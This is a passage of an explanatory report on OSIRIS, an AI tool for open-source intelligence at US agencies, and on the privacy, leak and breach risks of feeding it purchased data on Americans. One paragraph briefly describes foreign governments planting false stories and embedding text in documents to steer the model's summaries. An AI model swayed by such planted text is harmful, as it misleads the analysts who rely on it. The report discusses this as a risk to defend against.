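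Ellis also warned that the CIA could not let "the whims of a single company" limit its use of AI. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to lift restrictions on using its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump had ordered federal agencies to phase out the company's models. Anthropic challenged the order in court. It is not known whether the dispute affected OSIRIS, but the tool relies on several suppliers, which should have made it easier to replace one.

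A different office may also now run OSIRIS. In a speech on 30 June 2026, published as *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), CIA director John Ratcliffe said that Richard's directorate, the Directorate of Digital Innovation, had become the Directorate of Mission Systems and no longer had "offensive cyber or open-source duties." FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI* reported that the cyber work went to the Center for Cyber Intelligence. Ratcliffe did not say who took over the open-source work. In the 2024 debate, Richard had argued against a major reorganization because it would take six months to a year to sort out, and he thought the agencies could not spare that time while competing with China.

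## What are the risks to privacy and security?

The agencies class some data as open source that they would treat as secret if they had gathered it themselves. According to The Record, former acting CIA director Michael Morell said that if the agencies had collected commercial data by traditional methods, "we'd keep it in a safe."

### Why phone records count as open source

The agencies define publicly available information to include anything the public can get "by subscription or purchase." This covers both newspapers and phone location data sold by data brokers, which are companies that gather and resell personal information.

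An expert panel argued in a report for ODNI (2022), declassified three months before Nixon's Bloomberg interview, that this definition no longer made sense as a guide to privacy. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's long-term location records from a phone company. But brokers openly sell the same type of information about millions of Americans, and intelligence agencies can buy it. Even if brokers remove the names, a buyer can often restore them by matching the records with other data.

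The panel observed that no government could have forced billions of people to carry tracking devices, yet smartphones have had that effect, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The panel also warned that even with proper controls, the data could let the government look further into private lives than constitutional traditions allow (CBS News, 2023). In *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies' Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*, an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, Baumohl (2023) stressed the more basic problem that the agencies did not know how much of this data they were collecting or what they were doing with it. The panel's first recommendation was to catalog the data.

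AI search could make scattered records easier to combine. Suppose one dataset shows that a phone is at a certain house overnight and at a clinic on Thursday evenings. A property register names the owner of the house, who has posted on social media about a new job. An investigator could connect these records without AI, but would need a reason to try and the time to search three databases. A chatbot with access to all three might connect them in reply to one question, even if the analyst asked about the clinic and had no interest in the owner.

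ODNI's *Statement on the Intelligence Community's Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) warns that data people consider harmless on its own can raise serious privacy concerns "in the aggregate" as analytic tools improve.

Whether OSIRIS could build such a profile depends on what data it holds. It takes in some purchased data, but the public record does not show which datasets. Satellite images and foreign newspaper subscriptions would raise few of these concerns. Phone location data usually comes as long tables of coordinates, and a tool for summarizing text would probably need extra software to use them.

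However, the agencies have been planning to combine their purchases. The Intercept (2025) reported that ODNI wanted a shared portal for commercial data, including phone locations, property records, biometric data and social media content. The portal would help reduce the duplicate purchases Usher complained about, but it would also make the kinds of records in the example available through a single search. ODNI said the portal would follow privacy "best practices," and no public information links it to OSIRIS.

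Nixon said in 2023 that the CIA closely follows US privacy laws, Martin and Manson reported. That may well be true, but the panel objected to how much the existing rules allowed. Gilbert Herrera, the NSA's research director, had been more open about the difficulty in May of that year, telling Bloomberg that the agencies needed "to find a way" to benefit from large models without violating privacy.

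### Should the agencies use data about Americans?

At the June 2024 roundtable, Kristin Wood argued that the agencies need commercial data even when it includes Americans. Without it, she said, they could not compete with China or deal properly with cross-border problems such as drug trafficking and foreign spying. American companies and even hostile governments already have access to the data. She hoped companies could help reduce the privacy risks, but thought the need was great enough to justify amending the National Security Act of 1947, the law that created the CIA. The changes might include a new domestic intelligence agency, partly to address fears about police access to the information.

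Harding called Americans' privacy a "third rail" with Congress and said the agencies should leave it alone. Pulju notes that the agencies would then go less deeply into some of the subjects Wood wanted covered. Jason Barrett, who oversees open-source intelligence at ODNI, tended to agree with Harding, though he thought Wood's proposed consortium might find ways to use the data while protecting privacy.

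Wood is right that refusing to buy the data would not take it off the market. But a government can do things with the data that a broker cannot, including arrest people, so companies having it does not settle whether the CIA should have it too. Harding's argument, at least as Pulju summarizes it, is mainly political, and it would weaken if Congress became more permissive. Her rule would also be hard to apply because, as she had pointed out herself, large public datasets are hard to sort by nationality. An agency that avoided every dataset with Americans in it would lose a great deal of information about foreigners.

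Leaving the work to companies would not remove the privacy problem. Gordy said that Janes follows European privacy law, which limits the intelligence it can prepare on individuals.

The participants agreed that the White House and Congress must decide what the limits should be. In an earlier public discussion, Lindsay Rodman, a Defense Department lawyer, said that requiring a warrant to buy such data would create "serious obstacles," The Record reported. At a Senate hearing in March 2026, Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, was still asking whether the DIA was buying Americans' phone location data. The agency's witness would not say yes or no but said its purchases followed the law, according to Biometric Update.

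### The rules on buying data and using AI

ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) requires intelligence agencies to have a valid purpose for any commercial data they acquire, make reasonable efforts to find out where the data came from, and protect it according to its sensitivity.

Stricter rules apply to "Sensitive CAI" (commercially available information). The term covers data that an agency expects to contain a substantial volume of identifying information about Americans, or more than a minimal amount about matters such as their health, religion, finances or patterns of daily life. Before acquiring it, the agency must weigh its value against the risks and consider whether filtered or anonymized data would still meet the need. The agency's head, or a senior official acting for the head, must approve. In urgent cases the agency can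 complete these steps afterwards.

The strict rules do not cover much of what OSIRIS reads. They exempt newspapers, books and public records, and they apply only to commercial transactions, which leaves out social media posts that the division collects for free. Each agency's general rules on Americans' information still apply. For sensitive data, the policy suggests safeguards such as requiring written justification and senior approval for any search intended to return information about known Americans. That requirement would restrict a chatbot considerably, but an agency can choose a different safeguard, or add none if it decides that its existing protections are enough.

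The policy appears to remain in force. *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data* (2026) records a technical amendment on 6 February 2025, and ODNI still listed the policy in July 2026. The U.S. Space Force's *Headquarters Space Force Guidance Memorandum on Proper Use of Commercially Available Information* (2026) was its first step toward a publication implementing the policy, which suggests that some agencies have been slow to adopt it. The policy also requires a public report every two years, and the official web page *Commercially Available Information* lists what is presumably the first, a 2026 report declassified on 15 September.

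Intelligence Community Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers the AI systems themselves. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed it on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. It requires agencies to audit their AI periodically, assess its impact and list each model in a central registry. Agencies must normally tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data. Staff remain responsible for any conclusions they reach with the help of AI.

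The directive is less specific about Americans' data. It requires the intelligence community's chief AI officer to write guidance for AI that analyzes such data or might reveal it in an answer, but does not specify what the guidance should allow. Agencies can also waive minimum risk-management practices if they report the waiver within three days. A later technical amendment reflects President Trump's repeal, on 20 January 2025, of an order on diversity in the federal workforce. The amendment notice mentions no change to the privacy or audit rules, and ODNI does not appear to have replaced the directive since.

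### Planted stories, leaks and revealing questions

A foreign government could try to mislead American analysts by placing a false story in several outlets, and an AI summary might then describe the story as widely reported. Unlike an accidental model error, this falsehood would be chosen by the government, which could keep adjusting it until the model repeated it. A document could also include text meant to influence the model, for example by changing how it describes other documents.

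The division began by monitoring foreign radio, so it has long dealt with propaganda. Its specialists can treat a false broadcast as evidence of what a government wants people to believe, but only if they know who made the claim. A summary that omits this makes their work harder. Careful selection of sources should exclude many newly created websites, but an established newspaper can also repeat a lie. There is no public evidence that anyone has deceived OSIRIS in this way.

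Leaks could come from the models or from the companies that supply them. A supplier might keep the questions and documents it receives, or use them to train a later model that repeats parts of them to another customer. In 2023, the CIA declined to tell Bloomberg how it would prevent leaks. OSIRIS relies on several commercial models, and officials have not said whether these run entirely on government-controlled computers. If they do, the suppliers may never see the questions.

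Directive 505 requires agencies to judge whether each AI system could reproduce classified data it has been given. If it could, its output normally takes the highest classification of anything in that data. This matters less for a tool that works with open material. But the directive also tells officials to consider "classification by compilation," in which unclassified facts become sensitive enough to be classified when they are collected, and a good summarizing tool collects facts quickly.

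Analysts' questions may be more sensitive than the documents. Security officers already worried about ordinary searches on unclassified systems, and people tend to tell a chatbot more than they type into a search box. For example, a search for a port's name would reveal little, but a request to compare three explanations for unusual activity there last week would reveal what the analyst had noticed and did not yet understand. In its policy on commercial data, ODNI tells agencies to consider a similar risk, that vendors could see or reuse their search terms.

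Some participants in Pulju's roundtable thought people exaggerated the danger of exposing priorities. One joked that anyone could guess the topics on the agencies' official priorities list in about ten minutes. That is probably true of broad subjects such as China's navy, but interest in a particular ship or official would be much harder to guess. Collectors can disguise their interests, though the participants acknowledged that this costs more.

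### The breach of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (The New York Times, 2026) disclosed an intrusion into an open-source intelligence analysis system. Unnamed sources said the breach had affected the CIA, ODNI and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery. It had exposed some unclassified information, but it was not clear what. *CIA hacked in cybersecurity breech* (Backus and Miller, 2026), citing the Times, reported that information at other government agencies was also believed to have been exposed.

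Officials said little about the cyberattack. A CIA official told the Washington Examiner that there had been "a disruption to an unclassified network," but that it had not affected classified systems and the agency had resolved it (Inquisitr, *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports*, 2026). An ODNI official said the incident had not disrupted critical capabilities or classified systems. Unnamed sources gave other reporters similar assurances, including one who told Starks that the exposure was limited and that no other systems were currently at risk (*Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, 2026).

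Investigators had not established who was responsible. Two of the Times' sources said early signs, including the suspected use of an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer had released, pointed to China. The tool had been publicly available since July, so its use is weak evidence of who was behind the attack. China routinely denies hacking American agencies.

The assurances about classified systems do not resolve the main privacy and security concerns, because purchased personal data and analysts' questions can both sit on an unclassified network. Cooper (2026) reports in *An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says* that the system draws on material from private data brokers. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that seeing analysts' searches would give an adversary a good idea of American "intelligence priorities and blind spots." No official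 has said whether the intruders saw any searches or personal records.

Officials also have not named the system. OSIRIS is an obvious candidate because it is also used to look for insights in open-source material and serves all three agencies. But the agencies use other open-source tools and share a separate system for storing the material, and any of these could fit the description.
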